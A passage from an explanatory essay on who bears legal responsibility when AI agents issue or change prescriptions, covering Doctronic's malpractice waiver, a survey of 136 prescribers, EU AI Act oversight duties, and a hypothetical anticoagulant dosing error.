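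Officials objected that Doctronic was helping to issue real prescriptions and exercising the kind of judgment for which doctors face malpractice claims. They proposed that it delete the malpractice waiver, stop denying that a doctor-patient relationship exists for renewals, and exempt renewal claims from the cap.

These were sensible demands, though the state made them about four months after the launch. A court might have refused to enforce the waiver anyway, since judges are often reluctant to let health care providers use contracts to avoid liability for negligence. But a patient who reads that she can't sue may never ask a lawyer. A patient who couldn't recover much from Doctronic would also have more reason to sue the physicians who reviewed its renewals.

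### What 136 prescribers thought

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) used an anonymous online questionnaire to ask 136 American prescribers who should answer for an AI system's mistakes. Three-quarters were physicians, and nearly all the rest were nurse practitioners. Of the 136, 86% already used AI at work.

Few of them wanted AI to prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it for otherwise uncomplicated patients and 14% for patients with complex medical problems. For high-risk refills and all new prescriptions, 5% or less supported it for either kind of patient, and more than 83% opposed it.

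About 67% of respondents said they would not permit AI prescribing unless the system passed cases to a clinician when its confidence fell below a set level. Only 5.3% thought the AI company should be mainly responsible for choosing that level.

The researchers then described four cases in which an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. For each case, the prescribers used a scale from 0 to 5 to rate the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator that cleared the agent, the health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient.

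| AI's confidence | Clinician's part | What the ratings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None; the agent neither reported its confidence nor asked for review | Organisations rated well above individuals |
| High | None, as above | Same, with the AI company rated 0.29 points higher than when confidence was low |
| Low | The agent asked for review, and the clinician agreed and recorded why | Organisations still above individuals, but the statistical evidence was weakest |
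| High | The clinician reviewed and agreed, as above | Organisations above individuals, with the clinician rated 0.16 points lower than when confidence was low |

The prescribers rated patients as the least responsible in every case, even though the patients had consented to the use of the agent. So the prescribers didn't think a consent form transfers much responsibility to the patient, which is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's terms.

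LaRocco and colleagues conclude that prescribers hold organisations more responsible than individuals. This helps clinicians less than it seems to, because the score for individuals averages the clinician with the patient. If someone rates the clinician 4, the patient 1 and each organisation 3, the organisations score 3 and the individuals 2.5, even though the clinician has the highest rating. The researchers also note that the pattern does not hold when the agent asks for review, which is the situation in ordinary sign-off.

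They also suggest that clinicians accept more responsibility when the AI system discloses its uncertainty. The evidence is a 0.16-point difference on a five-point scale in an exploratory comparison. In the cases with review, the clinician had also agreed with the prescription and recorded the reasons. The prescribers may have blamed the clinician for agreeing, regardless of what the AI system had disclosed.

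Most of the prescribers worked for a single university hospital system, and the researchers think people with negative views of AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey didn't test whether prescribers would accept responsibility for a case they had little time to review. The prescribers are also the people patients would sue, and one wrote that providers who take on liability should be paid for it. The survey is useful evidence of what clinicians would agree to, but it can't establish who should be responsible for harm.

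LaRocco and colleagues propose dividing liability according to the cause of the system's uncertainty. The clinician would answer for the result if several treatments were reasonable and the clinician chose one. The developer would answer for it if the system had too little data on similar patients and failed to detect that limit. Mrs Doyle's case fits neither description. The dosing rule is clear and she is a typical patient for the drug, so the agent would probably have given the wrong dose with very high confidence.

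### What European law asks of the person who oversees AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

Article 26(2) applies to hospitals and other organisations that use the systems. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. A clerk would lack the competence to oversee dose changes. A first-year doctor might have the competence but lack the authority if only a consultant could reject the agent's draft. A pharmacist with 200 drafts to clear in a morning could argue that the hospital had not provided the necessary support.

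The EU has postponed these duties beyond August 2026, the enforcement date that Dennstädt and colleagues give. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, so it would probably apply to an agent that changes doses. Hospitals may need the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU-commissioned study felt ready.

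Breaking the EU AI Act's high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The fine doesn't compensate the patient, though the patient's lawyer could use the breach as evidence that the hospital was careless. Software that only tidies the wording of a leaflet may not count as high-risk. The Act doesn't apply in British hospitals.

American hospitals have nothing as specific. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends that hospitals set up governance, train staff, monitor the tools locally, tell patients when AI affects their care, and report safety problems confidentially. Each hospital decides for itself who is competent to sign what.

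### If Mrs Doyle has a stroke

Suppose the order for 2.5 mg takes effect and Mrs Doyle has a stroke four months later. Who is responsible depends partly on who signed. The table assumes that all the signers work for an American hospital.

| Signer | What they could have known | What a competent person in that job would probably have done | Who probably answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering doctor | The chart had both weights and no obvious reason for a change | Asked why the dose should change now, or left it until morning | The doctor, who gave the order, and the hospital as employer |
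| Pharmacist using a protocol | The protocol required a weight from this admission | Looked for the newer weight and rejected the draft | The pharmacist and the hospital; the broken protocol would be strong evidence, as the manual was against Lloyds |
| Clerk | The words on the screen | Refused to sign a medication order | Mainly the hospital, for letting a clerk approve a dose |

The developer could be liable in all three cases, because its agent used an old weight when a newer one was available. The developer would probably blame the hospital for leaving the 58 kg entry where the agent could find it. The hospital would reply that every long-standing patient has old weights in her chart, and that software sold to hospitals ought to handle them.

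The doctor who originally chose 5 mg might also face a claim. Pharmacy Times' *Finger Pointing by Doctor and Pharmacist Over Refills* (2004) describes an Ohio case in which a surgical patient went home on warfarin, another anticoagulant, and died after a pharmacy gave him refills nobody had authorised. The court had to consider whether the surgeon shared liability. Mrs Doyle's doctor never saw the agent's draft, and would have a good defence unless they had ignored a warning about it.

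The clerk's position is different for the insurance form because checking the treatment history is part of a clerk's job. If the false "tried" led to harm, a court could reasonably ask why the clerk hadn't looked for a prescription, but not why they hadn't judged whether the expensive drug was necessary.

Mrs Doyle might still receive nothing from any of them, because patients sometimes have strokes on the full dose too. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 women like her have a stroke within a year on 2.5 mg, and 15 would have had one on 5 mg, so the lower dose caused only five of the 20 strokes. Courts usually require the patient to show that the mistake more likely than not caused her injury, so on these figures she would lose even if the signer had been plainly careless. Some American states would compensate her for the lost chance of avoiding the stroke. Causation was easier for Horton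 to prove, because her illness is a recognised effect of too much steroid.

When a lawsuit is likely to fail, discipline and the duty to explain matter more. English health care providers have had a legal duty since 2014 to tell patients about serious safety incidents and apologise. The Joint Commission expects American hospitals to tell patients about unexpected outcomes. Dennstädt and colleagues say that European hospitals will also have to explain an AI system's part in a decision when a patient asks. But the EU AI Act limits that right to certain listed uses, which may not include an ordinary change of dose.

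Somebody has to be able to give Mrs Doyle that explanation. A pharmacist can tell her which weight they used and why they thought it was current. A doctor can tell her what they expected the lower dose to achieve, or admit that they didn't ask. A clerk could only say that the order was on the screen. If the hospital had let the agent act alone and checked a sample of its orders afterwards, perhaps no one would have read this order before her stroke, and the hospital would have to find the 58 kg entry in the agent's logs.
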